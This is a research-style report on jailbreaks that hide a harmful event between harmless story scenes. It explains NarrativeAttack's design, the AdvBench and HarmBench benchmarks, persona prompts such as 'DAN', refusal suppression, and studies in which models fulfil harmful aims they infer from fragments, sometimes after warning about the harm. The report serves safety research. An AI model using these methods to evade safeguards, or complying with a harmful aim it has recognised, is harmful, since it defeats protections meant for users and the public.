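# Jailbreaks that hide a harmful event between the harmless opening and closing scenes of a story

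## What these story jailbreaks are and how they differ from other fictional prompts

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, normally decline to help with things like malware or weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to withhold. People have used fiction for this purpose since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. One recent variety gives the model story scenes from before and after a harmful event but leaves out the event itself. The model infers what happened in between and answers the request that the missing event implies.

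### Safety training, refusal and attack success rate

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and avoid certain behaviours. Training it to avoid those behaviours is called safety training, and it relies mostly on people's or other AI models' preferences between possible answers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

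*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a restricted prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. P is the harmful question that the attacker wants answered, and researchers normally take it from a test set. The paper sorts outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, and its example of an unclear case is a model that explains how to make a bath bomb when asked about a bomb. This loss of the original meaning is called semantic drift, and a success rate that ignores it can count off-topic answers as successes.

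Why does safety training leave gaps at all? The same paper offers two explanations. Under competing objectives, a prompt sets the model's training to be helpful and follow instructions against its training to be safe. Under mismatched generalization, the prompt lies within what the model learned from its huge general training set but outside the much narrower range that safety training covered. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts that the researchers tried in 2023. Those models are long out of date, but the explanations have lasted better than the numbers, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from both. A story plausibly exploits both too: continuing a plot is an instruction like any other, and safety data probably hold fewer harmful requests in the form of a plot than in plain words. (Most developers do not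 publish their safety data, so the last part is a guess.)

*SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 survey of 116 attacks and 63 defences, reports that current models refuse plain harmful requests more reliably than the models of 2023 did. It warns that this improvement does not carry over to jailbreaks. A model can refuse almost every harmful question asked directly and still answer the same question when it is disguised.

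To measure this, researchers send a set of attack inputs to a target model, which is the model under test, and a judge labels each answer. The judge may be another model, a purpose-built classifier or a person. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests for which the judge records a success. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for a single harmful behaviour, as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

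Here *y* is the behaviour the attacker wants, *g* is the attack method that produces the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and *f* is the target model. The model's answer, cut off after *T* tokens (word fragments), is *f*ₜ(*x*ᵢ), and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Over a whole test set, 130 successes on 520 requests give a success rate of 25%.

In this formula the judge receives *y* as well as the answer, so it can check whether the answer does what the attacker wanted. Many studies use a judge that only labels the answer "safe" or "unsafe". Both kinds of study report an "ASR", but the figures measure different things.

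### AdvBench and HarmBench

Studies in this literature often use two collections of harmful requests. One is AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built to test their own attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. One part of AdvBench contains strings that the attacker tries to make a model reproduce word for word. The other part, which most jailbreak studies use, contains short instructions covering profanity, graphic content, threats, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime and dangerous or illegal advice. An attack succeeds on an instruction if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry it out.

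The AdvBench paper reports 500 instructions, but the released data contain 520, as *SEMA* (2026) points out. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) attributes the difference to later updates. The set also contains many repeats, which is one reason *Graph of Attacks* (2025) used a subset of 50. *For Research Purpose Only* (November 2026) still uses the 50-item version as its main test.

HarmBench is broader and more carefully built. Mazeika and colleagues summarised the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and used the summary to guide them in writing 510 behaviours. Of the 400 text behaviours, 200 are standard ones that stand alone, 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 100 are contextual ones that pair a request with a background passage. The other 110 behaviours come with an image. *The Plot Twist* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025), the main study of hidden-event stories,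 used all 400 text behaviours and the 520 AdvBench instructions.

Other studies use different subsets of HarmBench. *SEMA* starts from the 320 text items in the official test split and drops the copyright and contextual ones, while *For Research Purpose Only* uses the 80 text items in the validation split. Two results labeled "HarmBench" may therefore come from different questions. The number of items also matters, because one answer changes the success rate by two percentage points on a 50-item set but by only about 0.2 points on a 520-item set.

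The two sets also have different baselines. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the unmodified requests, their judge labelled 0.77% of the AdvBench answers and 31.5% of the HarmBench answers unsafe. The model may not treat some HarmBench requests as off limits, or the judge may flag some harmless answers. Either way, an attack that scores 60% on HarmBench has raised the unsafe rate much less than one that scores 60% on AdvBench.

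### A story with its middle missing

The three-act structure divides a story into a setup, a climax and a resolution. A storyteller can show only the setup and resolution and leave the audience to infer the climax. For example, one picture might show a cake on a low table with a dog beside it, and the next might show an empty plate and the dog with icing on its muzzle.

Suppose one picture shows a dog near a cake, and a second shows the dog with icing on its muzzle. A viewer would infer that the dog ate the cake, although neither picture shows it eating. The first picture is the setup scene, the second is the resolution scene, and the eating is the hidden event. Either picture alone would be weaker evidence, because a dog near a cake might not eat it, and the icing could have come from a dropped bun. Combining pieces of the input to work out something unstated is called contextual inference,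 and a hidden-event jailbreak depends on it. The attacker picks an event closely tied to the original request, so a model that infers the event has most of what it needs to recognise the request.

People routinely infer events that a story leaves out, which psychologists call bridging inference. Smith, Hutson and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging a Gap in Coherence*, showed students wordless picture stories in which some episodes lacked their middle picture. In one episode, a frog leaps into the air while a band plays, and then the saxophonist peers into his instrument. The missing picture shows the frog going into the saxophone. Students gave more explanations of what was going on when the middle picture was missing than when they could see it.

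*Understanding Moment‐to‐Moment Processing of Visual Narratives* describes an earlier experiment by Joseph Magliano and co-workers in which people thought aloud while looking at such stories. They mentioned the middle event 59% of the time when its picture was missing and 42% of the time when it was there. Having to supply the event seems to make it more prominent in the mind, and it can even produce false memories. In a football study that Smith and colleagues describe, viewers saw a player run up and then the ball in flight, and many wrongly reported having seen the kick. Readers also have to fill in events that writers leave out between sentences, as *Text and picture integration during bridging information processing* notes.

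Comics, novels and adverts routinely skip events, so a gap in a story is not by itself a sign of an attack. But none of this shows that a language model fills gaps by the same process as a person.

### Where the harmful material sits

Fictional jailbreaks come in several designs, and the difference that matters most is where the harmful material sits.

A hidden-event story leaves the harmful event out of its scenes. The main published example is NarrativeAttack, which Guo and colleagues aimed at unified multimodal models (single models that both interpret and generate images and text). NarrativeAttack's last turn does include the original request, among harmless questions, so "hidden" describes the event and not every word of the input.

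In other story jailbreaks, the user includes the harmful material in the text and asks the model to analyse or continue it. For *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short cyberpunk stories, each containing a harmful procedure, and asked models for a literary analysis of the plot. The average success rate across 26 models from nine providers was 71.3%, with roughly a third for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for Qwen3 Max. A model that complies extracts and elaborates on material already in the story, without having to infer that a harmful event took place.

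A role-play jailbreak needs no plot. The attacker asks the model to play a character, such as a criminal or an AI without rules, and can then ask the harmful question directly. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) list role play and fictional framing as separate techniques within one family in *Guarding the Guardrails*, and note that attackers often combine them. Their taxonomy has a different family for attacks that split a request into fragments the model must reassemble. A hidden-event story arguably belongs to both families, since it is fiction and the model must put the pieces together.

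The rest of this report focuses mainly on the hidden-event story because it relies most on inference. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that models refuse harmful aims less reliably when they have to infer them. Direct evidence on the hidden-event story is limited, and most of it comes from a single research group and a handful of models, so the report also draws on results from the other designs.

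They can help because the designs have an element in common. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) tested 20 models with three-panel comics. The first two panels set up a character and a situation, the last contains the harmful goal, and the model has to play along and complete the story. This combines role play with continuation and hides nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 25% of the plain-text requests. With comics, it gave a harmful answer to at least one version for 92% of the goals. Counting any successful version makes the attack look stronger, but the best single version still reached 78.5%. On the same two measures, plain text and any comic version, GPT-5 went from 4.5% to 31.5%, so models differ a great deal.

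Tan and colleagues also tested text-only versions of the same stories, which recovered a large part of the effect and on some models matched or beat the comics. Harmful requests pasted over unrelated images did little. The narrative therefore seems to weaken refusal more than the picture does, which makes the study relevant to hidden-event stories, since they also have a narrative. However, the study cannot show how much leaving out the event adds, because every comic states its goal.

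### Story jailbreaks from 2023 to 2025

This is history, and the success rates in it belong to the models of their day.

Most early jailbreaks were personas. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) sorted the prompts then in circulation and found that the most common type was pretending, in which the prompt gave ChatGPT a role instead of a direct task. In *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The title comes from the best-known persona of the time, "DAN". Five of the prompts reached a 95% success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, the success rates of about 71% of the prompts fell below 10%. A fixed text that thousands of people copy is easy to block, but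 rewording it can get it past the block. Changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 48% back to 86%.

The next jailbreaks used plots. Shen, Wu and colleagues found in *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (2024) that the old persona prompts hardly worked when played aloud to the model's voice mode. A short spoken story with a setting, a character and a plot raised the average success rate from 3.3% to 77.8%. That increase is too large to be noise, though the exact figures deserve little weight because the test covered only 30 questions.

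By late 2025 researchers were varying the form of the story. *Sequential Comics for Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models via Structured Visual Storytelling* (2025) spread a script over a series of comic panels, on the reasoning that safety filters handle text better than images. Song, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dagger Behind Smile*, placed requests in a scenario with a happy ending and reported an average success rate of 88.79% in at most two turns. NarrativeAttack, from the same period, was new in building the attack around the scene that the story omits.

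### Who the attacker is

The attacker in these studies is an ordinary user with no inside knowledge. Wei and colleagues describe the usual assumption, called black-box access. The attacker can type into a chat interface, read the answers and adapt to them, but cannot see the model's weights or training data, change the developer's standing instructions or edit earlier messages. Story attacks need only this access. Zou and colleagues needed white-box access, which lets an attacker see inside the model, to compute their attack strings on open models, though the strings then worked on closed models as well.

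Black-box attackers can have very different resources. Bisconti and colleagues allow the attacker a single text message with no follow-up. Guo and colleagues allow several turns and images, and their attacker also uses one model to write the scene descriptions, another to write the harmless questions, and a safety classifier to check each answer and show whether to try again. A determined amateur could do all of this. But success rates from the two setups should not be compared as if the attackers had the same chances, because the second attacker has more help and can retry.

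## How setup and resolution scenes point a model to the missing event

*STaR-Attack* (Guo, Du and colleagues, September 2025) introduced the design now called NarrativeAttack. The group later revised the paper, renamed the attack and softened one of the paper's main claims, about images that the target model generates itself.

The attack takes several turns. The target model first draws the setup and resolution scenes from written descriptions. It then receives a list of questions that includes the original request, picks the one that best fits the two pictures, and answers it. For the cake story, a harmless example of the original request is "What should I do if my dog has eaten a whole cake?" The model draws the two cake pictures, then picks the dog question from a list that might also include a question about how tides work.

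### Setup, event and resolution as a causal graph

Guo and colleagues represent the story as a directed causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the setup to the hidden event, and another from the hidden event to the resolution. A cake within reach of a dog leads to the dog eating it, and the eating leads to the empty plate and the icing. The paper writes the probability of the whole story as

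$$P(\text{setup},\text{event},\text{resolution})=P(\text{setup})\cdot P(\text{event}\mid\text{setup})\cdot P(\text{resolution}\mid\text{setup},\text{event})$$

The vertical bar means "given". The second factor is the chance of the event given the setup, and the third is the chance of the resolution given both the setup and the event.

The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any three events, even unrelated ones. Whether two scenes point to a missing event depends on how large the factors are. The setup has to make the event at least possible, and the resolution has to be likely if the event happened and unlikely if it did not.

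The equation is also a little more general than the graph. If the graph's two arrows were the only connections, the setup could affect the resolution only through the event, and the last factor would shrink to P(resolution | event). Guo and colleagues keep the setup in that factor, which seems right. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) shows what goes wrong without it. Carl goes to a shop desperate for flour tortillas and comes out very frustrated. Perhaps the cashier was rude, or perhaps the shop had only corn tortillas. Someone who weighs the setup and the resolution separately will blame the cashier, because rudeness annoys most shoppers and finding only corn tortillas annoys hardly any. The tortillas become the better explanation only when one connects Carl's frustration to what he wanted.

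The same researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to choose between explanations, both with and without letting it combine the two sentences. Combining them helped on one version of the test (72.0% correct against 65.3%) but not on the final version (68.6% against 68.9%). They had built the final version by filtering out items that were easy for BERT, which may have hidden the benefit. The example supports the point better than the scores do.

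Guo and colleagues add conditions on what the scenes may contain. Writing *R* for how relevant one thing is to another, on a scale from 0 to 1, they require

$$R(\text{event},\text{request})>\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon\le R(\text{scene},\text{request})<\delta$$

The event must be very close to the original request, so that a model that infers the event has nearly inferred the request. The setup and resolution scenes must each be related to the request, but less closely than the event is, and must be less overtly harmful than the event. These aims conflict because adding clues to a scene makes the event easier to infer but also makes the model more likely to refuse.

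### Working back from the scenes to the event

The graph runs forward in time, from cause to effect, whereas the model has to go backward, from the two scenes to whatever happened between them. Bayes' rule turns the one into the other. The step is an addition to Guo and colleagues' account, though Bhagavatula and colleagues use the same rule for harmless stories:

$$P(\text{event}\mid\text{setup},\text{resolution})=\frac{P(\text{event}\mid\text{setup})\cdot P(\text{resolution}\mid\text{setup},\text{event})}{\sum_{e}P(e\mid\text{setup})\cdot P(\text{resolution}\mid\text{setup},e)}$$

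The sum underneath runs over every event *e* that might have happened, and it makes the answers add up to 100%.

Suppose one of three things happened to the cake: the dog ate it, the guests ate it, or someone moved it to another room. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| What happened | Chance given the setup | Chance of the resolution if so | Product | Chance given both scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
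| The dog ate the cake | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.0600 | 89.3% |
| The guests ate the cake | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.0070 | 10.4% |
| Someone moved the cake | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.3% |

From the first picture alone, the guests are the most likely to have eaten the cake, at seven times the dog's chance. But an empty plate and a dog with icing on its muzzle are sixty times as likely if the dog ate the cake as if the guests did, so the probability that the dog ate it rises from 10% to about 89%.

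Most of the evidence that the dog ate it comes from the second picture, but the result also depends on the first. Suppose the first picture had shown the dog behind a closed garden gate, so that the probability started at 1% for the dog and 79% for the guests, and nothing else changed. The second picture would then raise the dog's probability to only about 43%. It also matters how well the rival explanations predict the second picture. With the original first picture, if these guests tended to feed scraps to dogs, the chance of the second picture under "the guests ate it" might be 0.05 instead of 0.01, and the dog's probability would reach only 63%.

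Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence for each event, but a language model might reach the same answer without performing this calculation.

### How well models fill gaps in harmless stories

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning abduction, which means inferring the explanation that best accounts for what one has observed. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, divides it into generating possible explanations and selecting the best one.

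Models are much better at selecting an explanation than at writing one. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on a collection built by Bhagavatula and colleagues, in which each item gives the beginning and end of a short story. On average, the models picked the right explanation 84.5% of the time but wrote an acceptable one only 38.2% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Random guessing would get half the answers right in the original two-option test, but not when the model has to write the explanation itself. A judge also compared each written explanation with a reference, so a sensible alternative could count as wrong. Even so, the gap is wide, and NarrativeAttack's use of a list of questions puts its task closer to selecting, which is easier.

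A gap in the middle of a story also seems easier to fill than one at either end. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026), in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, removed one to three sentences from stories, news reports and encyclopedia articles and had 20 open models write replacements. The models did worse when the missing piece was the opening or the close. But length and genre predicted difficulty better than position did, and short texts were harder, which suggests that a gap in a story of only two scenes would be harder to fill. Larger models were not reliably better. A model with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) had the top score, 4.02 out of 5, while one with 70 billion scored 3.71. So a small model may well be able to fill the gap in a hidden-event story.

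It is harder to tell whether a model inferred the missing event than whether a person did. Psychologists who leave the middle picture out of a story can measure more than the viewer's final answer. *Inference generation in older adults* explains that people look longer at the picture that follows a gap, a sign that they are working something out. Attack studies usually have only the model's answer. Likewise, a correct choice in AbductionBench does not show that the model used the evidence or weighed the alternatives.

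### Why the model picks the request from a list

A model given only the two scenes might infer the missing event, but it would still have to guess which question the attacker wants answered. Even if it is certain that the dog ate the cake, for example, the question could be whether cake is bad for dogs, how to get icing out of fur, or how to stop it happening again. The model would often answer a different question from the one the attacker intended, which would be semantic drift.

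Many other jailbreaks reach the same problem by a different route. They rewrite the harmful request until the model accepts it, and the rewritten version may no longer ask for the same thing. Guo and colleagues avoid rewriting by placing the original request, word for word, among harmless questions on other subjects. Their rule for the correct choice is

$$Q^{*}=\arg\max_{Q'\in C}R(\text{event},Q')$$

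where *C* is the list and *Q*\* is the question on it most relevant to the hidden event. If the model picks the original request, nothing has been lost in the wording.

The list does not fully prevent drift. The model can pick the wrong question, or pick the right one and then write about something else. In the revised paper, 88% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers on AdvBench were unsafe, but only 42% were both unsafe and relevant to the original request.

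A more basic problem is that the rule ranks the questions by how relevant they are to the *event*, but the model receives only the scenes and could simply pick the question that shares the most with them. In the cake example, a model could choose the question about a dog and a cake over one about tides because the scenes contain a dog and a cake, without working out that the dog ate anything. Because the other questions have nothing to do with the story, a model that infers the event and a model that matches topics will choose the same question.

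A harder list of options would show whether a model had inferred the missing event or only recognised the topic. *Black Swan* (Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) used such a list for harmless videos of accidents and surprises. It showed a model the start and end of each video, hid the middle, and asked which of three descriptions matched the hidden part. Many of the wrong options were guesses by people who had seen only the start, and the ending ruled them out. These options fit the scene, so recognising the topic is not enough to choose correctly. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, was right 65.1% of the time, against 90.0% for a person. Those scores are now out of date, but the design is still a good basis for a fair test. For the cake story, the list would include a question about guests who eat too much and another about carrying a cake safely between rooms.

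### What a unified multimodal model adds

A unified multimodal model can draw the scenes and later interpret its own drawings. Guo and colleagues originally presented this as a separate vulnerability, which they named Cross-Modal Generative Injection. They describe an attacker who first has the model generate a picture packed with information, which the model then takes in all at once when it interprets the picture. A safety check on text might catch a written account of the same event but miss the picture.

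The revised paper gives the model's own drawings a smaller role. When the group replaced them with pictures from another unified model or a separate image generator, the attack worked about as well. It also worked on two models that interpret images but do not draw them. Guo and colleagues now attribute the attack's success to the coherent story that runs through the scene descriptions, the pictures and the final question. They describe self-generated images mainly as a convenience, because the attacker needs no other image tool and can do everything inside one ordinary conversation. This makes the attack easier to carry out, but it does not make the images especially persuasive.

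The written scene descriptions also stay in the conversation after the model has drawn pictures from them. By the last turn, the model has the story in both words and pictures, so a correct choice does not show that it understood the pictures.

NarrativeAttack does not ask for an answer after the first scene, so the model has no earlier answer to stick to. If it did ask, showing the scenes one at a time might mislead the model. In one part of AbductionBench, models had to name the group behind a cyberattack as the evidence came in over several turns, and in 78.5% of cases they gave the same name at every turn. A model that settled on the guests after the first cake picture might likewise keep giving that answer.

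### The parts of the attack that are not narrative

The attack has to get the model to pick out the original request and then answer it. The model may pick out the request by inferring it from the scenes. But NarrativeAttack has other parts that make the choice easier or push the model directly towards answering, and none of them needs a story. Guo and colleagues used unmodified requests as a baseline, which had none of these parts. The gap between the baseline's success rate and the attack's therefore reflects the combined effect of the story and these other parts, and the story might account for most of the gap or only a little of it.

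The last turn contains the original request word for word, so the model can read the harmful question and does not have to reconstruct it. On the first attempt, the original request is the only item on the list, so the model has nothing to choose between. The story may still help on that attempt, perhaps by making the question look like part of a game. But that would be an effect of how the request is presented, and would not show that the model had inferred the event.

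The last turn also includes a sample question with a full answer. Such examples can change a model's behaviour even without a plot. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) tested four models on mixtures of helpful answers to harmless requests and helpful answers to harmful ones. The two kinds of example had different effects, and the harmless ones made some models more compliant with harmful requests and others less. The most recent examples had the most influence. NarrativeAttack's standard sample is harmful, so a model may be copying its pattern. The sample's contribution evidently varies by model. When Guo and colleagues replaced it with a harmless one, the success rate on AdvBench fell by about 25 percentage points for one model and by about two for another.

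A prompt may also include instructions that discourage refusal, which Wei and colleagues described in 2023 as a separate family of jailbreaks called refusal suppression. These instructions exploit competing objectives, because a model may follow an instruction about how to phrase its answer even when that rules out its usual way of declining. They affect whether the model answers and have no bearing on whether it understood the scenes. A model could infer the event correctly, recognise the request as harmful, and still answer because of the instruction, or it could answer for the same reason without inferring anything.

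Finally, the attacker retries after a failure, and extra attempts raise a success rate even when the attack itself gets no better. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula for *K* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*:

$$P(\text{at least one success})=1-(1-p)^{K}$$

An attack that works 30% of the time on a given request would succeed at least once in three attempts about 66% of the time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likewise points out that if one success is enough, repeated sampling can trivially improve any jailbreak whose target gives varying answers. The 66% figure is only a rough guide for NarrativeAttack, because its list gets longer after each failure and so its attempts are not independent. Guo and colleagues argue that a longer list forces the model to rely more on the story, and that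 the extra harmless questions help conceal the harmful one. A success on a later attempt could come from the model inferring more from the story, from better concealment, or simply from the additional try.

The retries also affect the scoring, because the original version used the same classifier to decide whether to retry and to label the final answers. If an attack retries until that classifier labels an answer unsafe, some of the recorded successes will be false positives.

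## Whether models refuse a harmful aim that they have to infer

NarrativeAttack combines inference with a sample answer, a list of questions and repeated attempts, so its success rate doesn't measure how inference alone affects refusal. Fu and colleagues tested inference without those extras. They cut a harmful request into fragments, none of which stated the whole request, and asked the model a neutral question about them. The model got only one attempt, and the input had no plot, no role to play and no instruction against refusing.

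### Cutting a request into fragments

The requests are the first 100 in AdvBench. For each one, a language model wrote three sets of fragments. If the aim were to bake sourdough bread, one fragment in the simplest set would give the ingredients and another would give the steps, and the target model would only have to combine them (single-hop aggregation). The next set has three fragments, each depending on the one before. Someone makes a starter, uses it to raise a dough, and bakes the dough (chain reasoning). The hardest set has four fragments and leaves one connection unstated. Two of them might mention flour and water in a jar and a mixture that bubbles after some days, and the model must infer that this is a sourdough starter before it can use the other two (multi-hop deduction).

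The fourth version, the control, contains the original request word for word, so the model has nothing to infer. All four versions end with the same neutral question, which asks the model to combine the inserted information.

Each version comes in three lengths. The shortest contains only the fragments and the question. In the other two, the fragments appear at random places in 16,000 or 64,000 (about the length of a short novel) tokens of unrelated text from books. Fu and colleagues gave the resulting 1,200 inputs to 15 models.

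They also had a second model check all 300 sets of fragments. No single fragment stated a whole request, and the fragments together implied the request in 98.3% of the sets. In 53.7% of the sets, though, at least one fragment hinted at harm. Fu and colleagues then had a different model write new fragments and retested GPT-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Its scores changed by 3.4 percentage points on average, so the findings do not seem to depend on how one model writes fragments.

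A judge model compared each answer with the original request and scored it from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the answer fulfils the request. The safety ratio is the share of answers that score below 5:

$$\mathrm{SR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{score}(r_i)<5\big]$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the answer to input *i*, *N* is the number of inputs, and the bold 1 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

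"Safe" is broader here than "refused". An answer scores 4 and counts as safe if it contains prohibited content but does not directly deliver what the user wanted, or if it misses the point. The ratio therefore leaves out some harmful answers. The judge is given the original request, so an unsafe answer about something else should not count as a successful attack. Three judge models gave identical scores to more than 96% of a sample of answers, but they could share the same mistakes. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that human raters would help with borderline answers.

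### How much safety drops when the aim is implicit

With no added text, the average safety ratio was 100% for explicit requests, 60% for the two-fragment sets, 54% for the chains and 52% for the sets with a missing link. At 64,000 tokens, the averages were 95%, 45%, 41% and 40%, respectively.

Most of the gap exists without any added text. It is 44 percentage points with the fragments alone (95% confidence interval 40 to 48) and 53 points at both longer lengths. This matters for hidden-event stories, which can be very short. Even when the prompt is short, a model can fulfil an implied aim that it would not fulfil if the request were explicit.

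The averages conceal very large differences between models. In the table below, "inferred" is the mean of the three kinds of fragment set.

| Model | Explicit, no added text | Inferred, no added text | Explicit, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 100% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 71% |
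| GPT-oss-120b | 100% | 91% | 98% | 40% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 44% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 35% | 96% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 27% | 55% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 8% | 91% | 22% |

All eight models score perfectly on explicit requests (first column), so a test with only those requests would make GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash look equally safe. With fragments, GPT-5.2's score falls by 15 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 92.

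Longer text affects models differently. GPT-oss-120b falls from 91% to 40%, while Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemini 2.5 Flash become somewhat safer. These two may score as safer because a model that overlooks a fragment in a long text cannot give a complete answer, and an incomplete answer counts as safe. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash often fulfils even the explicit request.

The pattern held when Fu and colleagues ran three of the models on all 520 AdvBench requests. On inferred aims, the models averaged 81% with no added text and 47% at 64,000 tokens, while their average on explicit requests stayed above 97%. The gap was smaller on 100 HarmBench requests. With no added text, GPT-oss-120b scored 97% on explicit requests and between 92% and 96% on fragments. At 64,000 tokens, it scored 91% on explicit requests and about 70% on fragments.

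The safety ratio for inferred aims also varied with the subject of the request. Averaged over all models and lengths, it was 33% for cybercrime and 62% for harassment. Every category had a gap, but some contain only a few requests.

### Failing to understand and failing to refuse

A model might fulfil a harmful aim because it failed to infer the aim from the fragments, or it might infer the aim and fulfil it anyway. To distinguish these cases, Fu and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on a related subject, cut it up in the same way and asked the same neutral question. This time they measured whether the model reconstructed the aim.

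GPT-oss-20b reconstructed harmless aims 100% of the time in the hardest condition, with a missing link and 64,000 tokens of text. When the aim was harmful, its safety ratio in that condition was 40%, so 60% of its answers fulfilled the aim. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash reconstructed at least 95% of the harmless aims in every fragment condition, but at 64,000 tokens their safety ratios fell as low as 37% and 2%, respectively.

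So the unsafe answers do not come from an inability to combine fragments. That inability would probably have made the models look safer, because a model that cannot piece the information together will seldom fulfil the original request. The harmless control adds evidence that the models could have recognised the aim, but it does not prove that they did so when they failed. A model can combine several facts into a fluent answer without recognising what someone might want the answer for.

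The control is also small, covering only three of the 15 models. Its accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 items per condition. With 20 items, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 83%, which would still be high enough to support the conclusion.

A stricter control would test whether the model understands the *same* harmful request that it fails to refuse. Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, did this for requests in an unusual script, such as Arabic in Latin letters. Bin Safi showed each of ten open models a rewritten request with four possible meanings and measured the probability it assigned to each. The models wrote no reply, so they could not refuse. Each item appeared four times, with the correct option in a different position each time, because small models tend to favour a particular position. Bin Safi also discarded results from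 models that could not pick out an exact copy of the text they were shown.

One of the models, Qwen3-4B, identified the meaning of 78.5% of the requests in Latin letters but refused only 5% of them. It refused 94% of the same requests in Arabic script. Across the models, understanding a request roughly doubled the chance of a refusal, but the models still failed to refuse 82% of the requests they understood.

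Most of the answers that replaced refusals were off topic, and only 1.0% of all 12,000 responses contained specific harmful content, so the lack of a refusal does not show that a model complied. Fu and colleagues, by contrast, counted an answer as unsafe only if it fulfilled the request. Unusual scripts also differ greatly from stories. But the method would also work for a harmful hidden event, with a list of possible events like the one *Black Swan* used for harmless videos.

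When the models first decoded a request and then answered their own decoding, refusals rose in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and script that Bin Safi tried. This fits the idea that models refuse more readily when the request is stated plainly.

Related work on agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) suggests that seeing all the pieces of a harmful task together is not enough to make them refuse. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) gave coding agents a harmful job in three stages. Letting an agent remember all three stages closed only about half of the gap, and GPT-5.4's rate of harmful compliance fell by just two points. *Divide and Inject* (2026) reports that agents can rebuild a malicious aim from fragments in separate tool outputs and act on it.

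### Whether more reasoning helps

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often adjust the reasoning effort. Fu and colleagues varied this setting on GPT-oss-120b and averaged the results over the three kinds of fragment set.

With no added text, the safety ratio was 72% at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. At 64,000 tokens it was 12%, 40% and 63%. Raising effort from medium to high therefore made little difference on short inputs. It helped much more on long ones, though the model still fulfilled more than a third of the harmful aims at high effort. Because effort changes the score this much, a published attack result is hard to interpret unless it states the effort setting.

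Fu and colleagues examined the reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) of GPT-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens to see what the extra reasoning changed. They sorted the unsafe cases into two groups: those where the model combined the fragments but did not recognise the result as harmful, and those where it gave a warning and answered anyway.

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe | Harm not recognised | Warned but answered |
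|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

The model had not recognised the harm in about 78% of the unsafe cases at low reasoning effort and about 57% at high effort. More reasoning seems mainly to help the model recognise what it is being used for, and does less to stop it from complying once it has.

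These categories come from *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found nearly the opposite pattern. The paper studied reasoning models on WildJailbreak, a public collection of test prompts. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases, the model identified the harm early in its reasoning but then justified answering anyway. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%. The most common justification was that adding a warning would be enough.

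Having to infer the aim may explain the difference. A model can hardly miss a request that is stated in the prompt, and most failures happen when it chooses how to respond. It can fail earlier if the request is only implied, because it may not detect the request at all. But the two studies used different models, prompts and judges, and 311 characters of reasoning leave little room to detect an implied request. The comparison is fairer at high reasoning effort, where the difference is smaller.

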